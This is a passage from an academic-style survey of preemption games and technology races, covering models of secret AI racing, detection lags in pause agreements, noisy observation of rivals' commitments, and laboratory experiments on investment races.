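With a lag, patience matters even when the hazard is constant, because the gain from cheating comes before the punishment. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 would raise L* at a hazard of 0.9 from 0.61 to 0.98.

The model's time units are arbitrary. If one unit is 50 years, as in the last section, a lag of 0.61 is about 30 years. But a race on that scale is slow, since racing raises a firm's own profit by only 4 per cent a year. If one unit is a year, the same lag is a little over seven months, and the firms discount the future at 300 per cent a year. If everything in the race happens ten times as fast, the longest tolerable lag is a tenth as long. The model therefore gives no limit in months on how long an AI developer could take to discover a rival's secret progress.

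Fudenberg and Koh also assume that undeployed models are harmless. If undeployed models could cause a disaster too, a firm that raced in secret would run extra risk before earning anything from it, so cheating would presumably be less attractive. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

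### A deadline in months

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the problem of late detection in terms of calendar time. Suppose two countries agree to pause AI development when the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The time to detect a breach plus the time to respond must therefore be shorter than the follower's catch-up time.

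At the start of the pause, the catch-up time is 12 months. It is longer than the original six-month lag because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and the follower could use all of its computing power if it broke the agreement. The catch-up time therefore falls to 8.6 months after a year of full compliance and 5.7 months after two years, although neither country's capability has changed. If the leader takes ten months to detect cheating, it would find out in time if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, but too late if the follower cheated a year into it.

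Monitoring can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. In Gan's example, a country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. If a cheat has a 32 per cent chance of being discovered in time, the average payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, the same as from cooperation. At the start of the pause, this requires monitoring that uncovers a breach in about 31 months on average. After two years, the average would have to be about 15 months. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so the agreement depends on neither country trying.

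Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. They also depend on the assumption that being overtaken is itself a serious loss. In Gan's calibration, a leader that missed a breach and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts. The deadline matters only if a rival could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

In other settings, a fixed lag can become too long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, L* stays the same while the firms keep pacing, because the speed of a secret race never changes. If a cheating firm could move faster after each year of restraint, monitoring would have to get faster too.

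### Stopping for good

So far, the delay in seeing a rival's moves has protected a firm that sped up, but in *Racing to Ruin* it exposes a firm that stopped. Each firm develops at full speed until it chooses to stop, and the model treats stopping as permanent. As long as either firm continues, both can lose everything. Once both have stopped, that risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

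Fudenberg and Koh can put limits on how far the race goes if the firms see each other's decisions immediately. A firm that continues a little longer raises its profit but risks disaster in the meantime. The upper limit is the point where the hazard reaches the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, assuming the firms are level and the rival goes no further. Before that point, a firm would want to continue even if it believed its rival was about to stop.

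The race never goes beyond this limit because either firm can end it there by stopping, and both would rather end it than continue. If one firm stopped, the other would see that it was racing alone and prefer to stop as well.

The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival's technology had never advanced, leaving it in effect a monopolist. The two limits can be close. In one of the paper's examples, two firms sell the same product, research lowers their production costs, and the hazard is 0.5. The leading firm's technology ends up between 0.51 and 0.59. Either both firms stop together at the upper limit, or they stop one after the other and neither reaches it.

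For the profit function in the last section, the two limits are the same, and the firms stop when the hazard reaches a, the gain from a firm's own capability. The harm from a rival's progress does not affect when they stop. If the hazard is above a from the start, both firms stop immediately. In this model, nobody has to enforce the stop as long as each firm can see that the other has stopped.

### Slow news of restraint

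Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. News arrives at rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is conclusive but doesn't include when the rival stopped. Until it arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped.

The paper's main example has a discount rate r of 0.1, a hazard λ of 1, a gain from capability a of 0.5, and a loss from capability b of 0.25. These parameters do not meet the paper's condition that r exceed a − b, but the high hazard keeps all the values finite. With perfect observation, both firms would stop immediately. The table gives a firm's value per unit of its current profit.

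| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and its rival never finds out | 0.74 |
| The firm stops, and its rival stops on finding out (ω = 1) | 4.68 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm stops on finding out (ω = 1) | 6.88 |
| Both stop now | 10.00 |

A firm that stops first loses 0.44 if the rival never finds out, because the rival's progress erodes its profit while the danger continues. If the news gets through before a disaster, the firm secures a safe income for good. The values of stopping first and racing forever are equal when ω is

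ra/(λ − a + b) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

If the firms detect each other's moves at or below a cutoff rate, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops, and a disaster is then certain. Above the cutoff, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium. At any rate of detection, both firms can stop immediately if each expects the other to do so. But below the cutoff, a firm that expects its rival to continue has no reason to stop first.

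A rate of 1/15 means an average lag of 15 units of time, whereas a race causes a disaster after one unit on average. The news would reach the rival before a disaster only one time in 16. That is enough to deter preemption because the safe income is worth 10 and racing only 1.18. A higher hazard lowers the cutoff further, to 1/35 if the hazard is 2. The cutoff also falls if the firms do each other more harm by racing, and it rises if they are less patient or gain more from their own progress.

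If news arrives faster than this, the firms restrain themselves, but not immediately. Each would like the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gets ahead before it learns that its rival has stopped. This is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Fast detection keeps it short. If the average lag is 0.01, stopping second is worth only about 0.07 more than stopping first. While both firms hold out, they lose value at a rate of 7.5 per unit of time, so waiting another 0.01 loses about as much as a firm would gain by stopping second.

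Fudenberg and Koh turn this comparison into a limit on how far the race can go beyond the point where it would stop under perfect observation. For the example's profit function and hazard, the expected overshoot is at most

1/ω + e(λ + b)/(b(ω − ω₁)), where ω₁ = e(λ + b)(r + λ + b)/b

Here e is 2.718 and ω₁ is about 18.3. The first term is the time the second firm takes to learn that the first has stopped, and the second covers the time that both hold out. The average overshoot is at most 0.18 at a detection rate of 100 and at most 0.015 at a rate of 1,000. With a hazard of 1, the probability of disaster is at most 18 and 1.5 per cent, respectively. For rates between 1/15 and 18.3, the formula shows only that the firms eventually stop, not how long they take. The limit holds in every equilibrium, so the overshoot may be much smaller in most of them.

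### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would stop if it knew its rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption. In their model, a firm may be either rational or "crazy", and a crazy firm never stops, whatever it learns. A firm that didn't believe in the danger might behave the same way. Trust is then the odds that a rival is rational. Odds of 0.09, for example, mean a probability of about 8 per cent.

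Two rational firms can both stop racing on a date that each expects the other to keep, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it finds out. Either way, a firm that stops loses 0.44, compared with continuing to race, if its rival never stops.

The firm's potential gain differs between cases. If one firm goes first, the gain is its payoff when the rival follows minus its payoff from racing forever. At a detection rate of 1, this is 4.68 − 1.18 = 3.50. A higher detection rate increases the gain because a rational rival follows sooner.

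When both firms are due to stop on the same date, each has another option. It can keep racing and stop only when it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting for proof costs 10 − 6.88 = 3.12, since the firm keeps the danger alive after its rival has already stopped. If the rival never stops, waiting saves 0.44. Faster news makes waiting cheaper, so it makes joint stopping harder to sustain. (This begins only when the detection rate exceeds b, which is 0.25 here. If news is slower than that, the more tempting move is to stop slightly late, and the speed of the news doesn't affect it.)

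Each way of stopping is worthwhile only if the probability multiplied by its gain is at least 0.44. The table shows the results for a probability of 0.09.

| Detection rate ω | Odds × cost of waiting for proof | Odds × gain from going first | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.11 | Rational firms stop together, or nobody stops |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Nobody stops |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.46 | A rational firm may go first |

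At a monitoring rate of 0.3, rational firms are willing to stop together because they would lose too much by waiting for proof. Above about 0.43, they do better by waiting, and joint stopping breaks down. Stopping first isn't worthwhile until the rate reaches about 1.79. Between 0.43 and 1.79, rational firms race in every equilibrium and a disaster is certain. Better monitoring can therefore end joint stopping well before it makes stopping first worthwhile.

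For a given detection rate, Proposition 9 of the paper divides the outcomes into three zones by level of trust, meaning the odds that the rival is rational. At a detection rate of 0.5, the boundaries between zones are odds of about 0.10 and 0.21, or probabilities of about 9 and 17 per cent.

- With low trust, nobody ever stops.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once, but there is also an equilibrium in which nobody stops. Neither firm is willing to go first.
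- With high trust, going first pays if the rival is otherwise likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability is at most the square of the upper boundary divided by the actual odds. If the odds are twice the boundary, for example, it is at most one in four.

As detection gets faster, the lower boundary rises and the upper one falls until they meet at a rate of about 0.91 and odds of 0.13. Beyond that rate, the middle zone disappears. If the odds are above the boundary for going first but below the boundary for joint stopping, as in the last row of the table, one firm has to begin restraint alone.

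The restraint that returns at high detection rates is weaker than the joint stopping that was lost. At odds of 0.09 and a detection rate of 2, the upper limit on the probability that two rational firms never stop is 90 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent at a rate of 5 and to 30 per cent when detection is instant. Rational firms that stop together remove the danger between them at once. They can't do this when detection is instant and there is any doubt, because each loses nothing by waiting for proof. One of them has to stop first, and that requires odds of at least 0.049, however transparent the race is.

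If each firm has only an 8 per cent chance of being rational, both are rational less than 1 per cent of the time. In every other case, at least one firm never stops, and a disaster follows whatever the rate of detection. In this example, faster monitoring does harm only when each firm thinks its rival has a 7 to 12 per cent chance of being rational.

The band lies at such low probabilities because the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of safety is worth a gamble. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas put the band between about 34 and 42 per cent. For example, at a 38 per cent chance that the rival is rational, joint stopping fails at a detection rate of about 0.32 and going first becomes worthwhile at about 0.50. Faster monitoring could therefore do harm at more ordinary levels of doubt, but over a smaller range of detection rates.

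Monitoring and trust therefore can't simply replace each other. If firms trust each other, learning of a rival's moves fairly late is enough to deter preemption. If they don't, a modest improvement in monitoring may give each firm a reason to wait for the other.

### If stopping is not final

These results depend on stopping being permanent, but an AI developer that halts its training runs can usually restart them. Fudenberg and Koh say that if stopping were reversible, their upper limit on the race would no longer hold, even with perfect observation. Threats to resume could keep the firms racing past that limit, but could also support an earlier stop than either firm would otherwise choose. News that a rival had stopped would also be less useful, because the rival might later resume.

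The danger may not end when development does, either. If the most advanced technology stays dangerous after both firms have stopped, a firm can't escape the existing risk by stopping, and can only avoid adding to it. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh show that the upper limit then depends on how fast the hazard is growing. Under perfect observation, it is the point where the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit falls to

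growth of the hazard/(r + hazard)

With r = 0.1 and a = 0.5, a hazard of 0.2 would have to be growing by 0.15 per unit of time to stop the race, and a hazard of 1 would have to be growing by 0.55. Firms already facing great danger have less to lose by adding to it, so a higher level of risk can prolong the race. In the main model, by contrast, more danger always ends the race sooner.

The danger could also depend on how many firms are still developing. In that case, one firm stopping would make the race safer for the other, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this might encourage the remaining firm to continue for longer.

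In this model, news about a rival may arrive late but is always true, so a firm never hears that its rival has stopped when it is still racing. In practice, proof that a rival has stopped may be harder to obtain than proof that it has accelerated. A single powerful new AI model is enough to show that a firm has been racing, but no single observation shows that it has stopped everywhere.

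## Noisy readings and hidden progress

A firm that learns of its rival's investments late can still trust the information. If its readings of the rival's stock are prompt but contain random errors, it has to judge each time whether the rival has really invested, and it can't reverse its own investment if it builds in response to a false reading.

### When a follower doubts what it sees

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even a slight error in observing the first move can eliminate the advantage of moving first. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example. In a capacity version of that example, a leader first expands or holds back, and a follower then yields or competes. The table gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

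| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice exactly, the leader expands, the follower yields and the leader earns 5. If they chose at the same time, the leader would hold back, since it earns more that way whatever the follower does. The follower would compete, and the leader would earn 4.

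Now suppose the follower gets a report that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader will expand, it ignores the report. It yields even when the report indicates that the leader held back, because it takes that report to be one of the rare errors. But if the follower always yields, the leader does better by holding back and earning 6. Expanding therefore can't be part of an equilibrium in which each player picks one action for certain. The only such equilibrium is the one they would reach if they chose at the same time.

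Preemption is a commitment of this kind, so Bagwell's argument can support restraint. In the two-plant example, firm A built two plants early to keep firm B out. Suppose B sometimes receives a report of two plants when A has built none, or the reverse, and B is certain A is waiting. B then dismisses a report of two plants as a mistake and builds when demand is strong, so A's early plants would lose 3 on average. It is therefore an equilibrium again for both firms to wait, even though B's reports are usually correct.

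The argument weakens deterrence in the same way. If B is certain that A is holding back, it will also dismiss a true report that A has sped up, so A can speed up unanswered. In the capacity race, the argument leads back to fixed schedules. Two firms that each trust the other to build at a price of 0.15, and treat every contrary reading as an error, have no reason to depart from that trigger. Firms that see each other exactly can't rely on such schedules. The argument holds only if errors can be large enough to explain any reading. If readings are never more than 10 per cent out, a firm that sees one 50 per cent above the level it expected knows that its rival has moved.

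### Replies to Bagwell

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. When the observation error is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) give formulas for this equilibrium that also fit Bagwell's payoffs.

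| Accuracy of the report | How often the leader expands | How often the follower yields if told the leader held back | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 5.00 |
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 25–75% | 0% | 4.50 |

The leader now holds back exactly as often as the report is wrong, so a report that the leader held back is equally likely to be true or false. The follower is then willing to respond either way, and it competes just often enough to keep the leader from holding back more. Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three times in four.

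*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the point to more players. Except for special combinations of payoffs, when noise is small, there is an equilibrium close to at least one outcome that is subgame perfect without noise. But the equilibrium without commitment also survives, so the players still need some reason to expect one rather than the other.

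Real doubt about the leader is one such reason. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi 1999) reconsiders Bagwell's argument when the leader has private information about itself. In the example, suppose that 5 per cent of leaders are unable to expand and the follower can't tell which. If all the others expand and reports are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a report that the leader held back is true 84 per cent of the time, so the follower competes when it gets one. A leader that can expand then earns 4.98 by doing so and only 4.02 by holding back, and neither player needs to randomise. With these payoffs, this holds whenever the share of leaders unable to expand exceeds the error rate.

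A cost of observing the leader's action can damage commitment as much as errors in observing it. A follower that is certain what the leader has done won't pay even a small amount to check, and a leader that expects no check has no reason to keep its commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, a small observation cost leads to the same payoffs as if the leader's action were unobservable. Commitment can regain its value if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the second mover can pay for a more precise signal.

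Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction with students in Berlin, using different payoffs with the same structure. Leaders wrote down a choice, and a draw from an urn decided whether the follower received a true or a false report. With a 1 per cent error rate, 13 of 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With a 10 per cent error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with the same error rate, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11.

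The followers mostly believed the reports, competing in only 16 of the 212 cases in which they were told that the leader had expanded. Leaders learned this and exploited it. The result suggests that a small error rate need not destroy a commitment among people who usually believe what they are told. But each leader moved only once against any follower, and one false move could not set off another.

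### Matching a rival that has not moved

Firms that match every move face the opposite danger, because they trust noisy readings too much. In Novy-Marx's shared monopoly, two equal firms wait for a price of 0.30 before building, and each instantly matches anything the other builds early. Novy-Marx shows that this arrangement fails if each firm sees the other's capacity with even an arbitrarily small error. A firm that thinks it has fallen behind builds to catch up, its rival responds to the new plant, and they invest immediately until the price reaches 0.15.

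Errors in the readings don't cancel out, because a reading that is too high leads a firm to build, which it can't undo, while one that is too low only leaves it waiting, as it would have anyway.

In the running example, suppose each firm has 4 units, demand stays at 1.2 and every reading is 0.1 units too high or too low, with equal probability. Each firm builds up to its reading of the other's stock. One of them soon over-reads and moves ahead by 0.1. From then on, the firm that is behind over-reads half the time, and each time it does, it moves 0.1 ahead of the other. The larger stock therefore grows by about 0.05 units per reading.

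The firms stop matching at 11.3 units each, after about 146 readings. That takes 12 years if they check monthly and five months if they check daily. In Novy-Marx's model they check and respond continuously, so it takes no time. Smaller errors slow the process, but checking more often speeds it up.

Each firm is worth 36 at the start if the arrangement holds. After the collapse, which happens without either firm trying to cheat, each has spent 7.3 on new plants and is worth 26.6 net of that cost, assuming both keep building at 0.15 from then on.

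### Errors in the reactive trigger

Steg's trigger depends on the larger of the two stocks, so it too can respond to a false reading. But two firms that know the price and the level of demand can work out each other's stocks, so false readings require a further disturbance that the firms can't observe. This disturbance may affect the price or hide the true level of demand from a firm.

A small random change in price can cause a larger error in a firm's estimate of its rival's capacity. In the running example, if chance lowers the price by 1 per cent, B overestimates total capacity by 1.5 per cent. B knows its own stock, so it attributes the whole difference to A. If the firms have equal stocks, B overestimates A's stock by 3 per cent.

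Suppose each firm has 1 unit, the price has just reached the trigger of 0.15, and B misreads A's stock by 0.1. B's response then depends on what else it knows.

| What B knows exactly | B reads A's stock as 1.1 | B reads A's stock as 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The price, but not demand | Builds 0.09 units too early | Does nothing different |
| Demand, but not the undisturbed price | Does not build yet | Builds 0.47 units too early |

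If B knows the price and reads its rival's stock as 1.1, its trigger drops from 0.15 to about 0.145. The actual price is still 0.15, so B builds 0.09 units to bring the price down. If B reads 0.9, its own stock is the larger one, so the trigger doesn't change.

If B knows demand instead, the dangerous error is to underestimate A's stock, because B then believes the market has room for more capacity. As B builds, its own stock becomes the larger one and lowers the trigger, so B builds again. The response is so large because these firms use the most profitable version of Steg's rule, with c at 0.05, which is safe only if neither stock is below 1. With c at 0.025, the same error at the lower trigger of 0.125 would make B build 0.21 units. A more profitable rule can therefore make firms more vulnerable to errors.

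A single error does little lasting damage, because A catches up if both firms read correctly afterwards, just as B caught up after A's deliberate jump of half a unit. In both cases, the firm that builds too early loses far less than its rival. B therefore has little reason to pay for better readings, although A would like it to.

Repeated errors can push stocks up and keep them there. Suppose both firms know the price and read each other's stock often, with errors of up to 10 per cent. Eventually each firm acts on a reading that is 10 per cent too high. With demand unchanged, their stocks rise from 1 unit to about 1.09 units each and then stop. The firms then behave as if c were 0.045 instead of 0.05, which lowers each firm's value from 1.50 to 1.45.

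If the errors had no size limit, frequent readings would eventually push the firms close to the zero-profit trigger of 0.10, but not below it, because no reading can bring Steg's trigger below that level.

These figures only illustrate the risk, because they describe firms that apply the rule mechanically. Steg's proof that the rules are best replies assumes that both firms know the stocks exactly. A firm that knew its readings were unreliable might correct for the errors. It might also exploit its rival's errors, since a firm that jumps ahead gains if the rival underestimates the jump and so waits longer to catch up. Jumping ahead normally loses the firm so little that even a small gain of this kind could make it worthwhile.

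Novy-Marx presents the strategies of preempting preemption as robust to the problem that makes matching fail. In the version with a trigger of 0.15, a firm's desired stock does not change when its equal rival's stock changes slightly, so the firm barely responds to a small misreading. This holds only if the firm knows demand. A firm that relies on the price and reads its rival's stock as 1.1 would at first lower its trigger to about 0.146. But the trigger rises again as the firm builds and gains market share, so it would build only about 0.05 units too early, roughly half as much as under Steg's rule.

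### Tolerance bands and temporary punishments

A firm can ignore discrepancies within a tolerance band. In the matching example, a band of 0.1 would prevent all false alarms because no error is larger than that. But a rival that knew about the band could build up to its edge without provoking a response. If both firms tried to stay 0.1 units ahead, they would escalate deliberately, even without false alarms.

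Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a more forgiving kind of punishment in 1984. In their model, the members of a cartel see only the market price, which also moves by chance. If the price falls below a set level, they compete for a fixed time and then cooperate again. Price wars therefore break out even though nobody has cheated. Each firm knows this but still joins in because it expects the others to. The firms avoid Bagwell's problem by treating a bad reading as an agreed signal to compete, whatever they believe about its cause. Their strategies depend on history, since the same market conditions can lead to cooperation or to a price war.

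A calculation shows how wide a band should be. Suppose A could gain 1 each month by exceeding an agreed pace by 2 units. B measures the excess with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 unit, and punishes A if the reading is above a chosen limit. The punishment hurts both firms equally, and B makes it just severe enough to deter A.

| Limit | False alarm in a month | Chance of catching A | Cost of a punishment | Monthly cost of false alarms |
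|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 6.4 | 0.01 |

Under the cheapest arrangement, the firms rarely catch a cheat but punish severely when they do. The threat is credible only if they are willing to carry out the punishment. If no punishment can cost more than 2.1, the best limit they can set is 2.

Suppose B acts on the same information day by day. Each daily reading contains a thirtieth of the monthly excess, or 0.07 units, but its error still has a standard deviation of 0.18 units. Errors partly cancel over a month, and B loses that benefit by responding to each day separately. To deter A with punishments of 2.1, B now has to punish any daily reading above about 0.42. False alarms occur about every three months instead of every 44 months, and cost each firm 0.68 a month instead of 0.05. If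 mutual restraint is worth 0.5 a month to each firm, false alarms now cost more than restraint is worth.

Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved a much more general result of this kind in 2007. Collusion can become impossible when firms can adjust their output very often and learn about each other only through noisy prices. In the example, B could solve the problem by collecting readings daily and deciding once a month. A would then have more time before any response, so B has to weigh false alarms against the head start that waiting gives A.

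Irreversible investment also makes temporary punishments harder to arrange. A cartel can raise output for a few months and then lower it, but new plants remain after a punishment ends. In the matching example, after the price collapsed from 0.30 to 0.15, demand would have to double before the price reached 0.30 again. Forgiveness would still help, because each firm would be worth about 35.1 after paying for its new plants if the firms could go back to waiting for 0.30, compared with 26.6 if they never did.

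### Races in which progress is private

In some races a firm cannot observe its rival's progress and learns only that the rival has not yet invested. Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, study two firms competing for a single project that goes entirely to the first to invest. Each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's. They give the example of Wal-Mart, which opened stores in towns too small for a second discount retailer.

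Each firm invests when the project's income reaches

(β + h)/(β + h − 1) × (r − μ) × cost

Here h measures the fear of preemption: if income rises by 1 per cent to a new high, the rival invests with a probability of about h per cent. With the running example's values and a cost of 1, a firm that fears no rival waits until income reaches 0.10, when the project is worth twice its cost. If h is 1, it invests at 0.075, and if h is 3, at 0.0625. As h grows without limit, the trigger approaches 0.05, where the project only just covers its cost. (This is lower than the zero-profit trigger in the capacity race because nobody can enter later and hold down the winner's income.)

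Secrecy about costs delays investment if the firms' costs are equal. If each firm knew that the other had the same cost, they would undercut each other's triggers until both were at 0.05. When costs are private, a firm can't tell exactly how early it must move to be first, so it balances the risk of losing the project against the profit from waiting. Each time income reaches a new high and the rival has not invested, the firm also learns that the rival's trigger is higher than that.

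The formula suggests the opposite effect when costs are very unequal, with secrecy hastening investment. Suppose one firm's cost is 1, the other's is 2, and both know this. The higher-cost firm would lose money by investing below 0.10, so the lower-cost firm can safely wait until 0.10, the level at which it would invest without competition. If the lower-cost firm did not know its rival's cost and h were 1, it would invest at 0.075, because it would fear a rival that was in fact no threat.

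A firm may not even know whether it has a rival. In *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012), two potential competitors enter the race at random, secret times, and each reveals its presence only by making the move that ends the race. Private information again tends to reduce the profit firms lose by trying to preempt each other.

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) model two firms whose private information changes over time. Each firm's research improves its innovation in random steps that only that firm can see. Waiting has a cost but may bring further improvements, while the first firm to file for a patent has an advantage. In the equilibria they study, each firm files once its innovation meets a quality threshold, which falls over time.

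The standard falls because a firm that sees no patent from its rival still has reason to worry. The rival's innovation was not good enough a moment ago, but it may have improved since, and the longer the race has lasted, the more likely it is that the rival is close to filing. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, by contrast, the rival's cost never changes, so its inaction is always good news.

Under some conditions on the payoffs and the research process, the race lasts longer on average when progress is private than when both firms can see it. If progress is public, a firm that fears preemption is willing to file a patent on a smaller innovation. Its rival then lowers its own standard, which makes the first firm more fearful. Private progress slows this process because neither firm knows whether the other is about to file. Hopenhayn and Squintani infer that firms will patent less significant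 innovations when research results are more likely to leak. If a firm's payoff doesn't depend on the quality of its rival's innovation, secrecy also brings the firms closer to the timing they would choose as a team, although they still file too early.

This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's disaster race, where poor detection can keep both firms racing because neither expects its rival to notice its restraint in time. In the patent race, a firm gains from waiting even if its rival never learns that it has waited. Secrecy delays the patent, but research advances at the same average rate whether or not the firms can see each other's results.

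## What people and AI models do in experimental races

In the models so far, players' best choices follow from assumptions about what the players want and expect. Experiments can show whether people respond to the current state, follow a fixed plan or punish past behaviour. Most participants have been students or online volunteers playing for small sums under rules that everyone knows, whereas firms and states play for far more and can't be sure of the rules.

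### Investing first when rivals are hidden

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) tested whether people invest early for fear of rivals they cannot see. Groups of three students watched the value of a project rise and fall on a screen. The value tended to rise, but the project could expire at any moment. The first to invest received the value minus a private cost of 50 to 80 points, and the others got nothing. Nobody learned what the others had done until the round ended. In other rounds, each student had a project to themselves.

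In the 2008 working paper on the experiment, Anderson and colleagues report results for 72 students, who played 25 rounds with rivals. The students invested at a median value of about 66 with rivals, compared with 80 or 87 without, depending on how the value moved. The player with the lowest cost won about four times in five.

When they had rivals, the students seemed to wait until the project's value exceeded their cost by a fixed margin. The equilibrium rule is more complicated, but a well-chosen fixed margin would have earned almost as much. The students began with margins of 7 or 8 points, close to the most profitable level. By the end, the margins had fallen to about 4 points in one version and 3 in the other, so the students were investing too early to maximize their profit.

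The experiment supports Lambrecht and Perraudin's prediction that hidden rivals make firms invest sooner. But because the first investment ended the race, it can't show whether the threat of a later response would have deterred anyone from investing first.

There is less evidence on whether capacity keeps rivals out. *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2003) describes an experimental game in which firms could recover part of the cost of their capacity. In theory, the incumbent had no advantage, but it tended to keep the market.

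### When nobody can take an investment back

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, compared reversible and irreversible investment. They put 129 students in groups of three or five. Each period, students chose how much of an allowance to keep and how much to invest in a shared project that paid everyone in the group more as it grew. In the reversible version, they could also withdraw part of the project for themselves. The game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each period. Everyone saw the project's size and what each member had invested.

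| Version | Median stock after about ten periods | Markov perfect equilibrium | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, groups of three | 16 | 7 | 576 |
| Reversible, groups of five | 26 | 6 | 800 |
| Irreversible, groups of three | 306 | 44 | 576 |
| Irreversible, groups of five | 350 | 42 | 800 |

The Markov equilibrium correctly predicts that groups build more when nobody can withdraw, because members don't have to worry that others will take what they put in. If groups had played the most efficient history-dependent equilibrium, the reversible version should have done at least as well. The Markov equilibrium predicted the size of the irreversible stock much less accurately. Groups invested heavily at the start and had passed the equilibrium's final level of 64 by the end of the second period. In the reversible version, they later withdrew most of the excess.

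For a given project size, the students invested more if the others had invested more in the previous period, and this response was over four times as strong in the irreversible version. By one classification, 79 per cent of players in that version were conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, compared with 27 per cent in the reversible version. Battaglini and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference. It is surprising because irreversibility limits how members can punish each other. They can stop investing, but they can't shrink the project.

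Each member gained from the others' investment, so this was not a race. In a race, a player who built early because others had done so would harm its rival, and the extra capacity would be just as permanent.

### The current state or past behaviour

In *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) designed a game in which players who consider only the current state behave differently from those who also consider past choices. Two students repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and could see the state and each other's past choices. They started in a poor state, where mutual cooperation paid each of them 100 cents and moved them to a rich state. In the rich state, mutual cooperation paid 200 each, but a player who defected alone got 280 and left the other with 130. If both defected, they got 190 each and returned to the poor state.

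In the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, both players cooperate in the poor state and defect in the rich one, so they alternate between the two states and average about 139 cents a period. They would average 175 cents if they always cooperated, but each needs a reason not to defect in the rich state, such as the threat that the other will stop cooperating after a defection.

In the main version, 42 students each played 15 games. About a fifth of play fitted the Markov equilibrium. Roughly 30 per cent fitted strategies that cooperate until someone defects and then punish, and another quarter fitted tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Even so, cooperation in the rich state fell from just under 70 per cent in the first five games to just over 50 per cent in the last five.

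Players relied more on the state alone when Vespa and Wilson changed how the players' choices affected each other. In one change, a player's choice affected the other's future payoffs but not the current one. A half-built plant works this way, since it will lower the rival's profits later but not today. In another change, chance rather than the players moved the game between states. In *Experimenting with the Transition Rule in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson also find that players readily take into account how their choices change the future state.

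Complexity also seems to affect how people play. In an earlier version of the 2017 paper, Vespa and Wilson report that a richer set of states led to more Markov play, while small random shocks did not. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Vespa (2020) found that players sharing a resource had difficulty cooperating. Their most common behaviour fitted Markov strategies even when the gains from cooperation were large, though less often as those gains grew. Battaglini and colleagues note that cooperation in this game may be possible when players have two actions to choose from but not three.

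These results give some reason to expect players in capacity races to respond mainly to the current state, because such races have many possible stocks and investments. They don't show which state-contingent rule players would choose. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs who drew on the same resource in continuous time ended up at several different steady states. Different groups of firms could likewise settle on different equilibria among the many in Steg's model.

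### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online volunteers acted as two companies racing to develop a technology. Every round, each player chose a safe move, worth 1 step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose the safe move and 2 if both chose the unsafe one. If only one chose the unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

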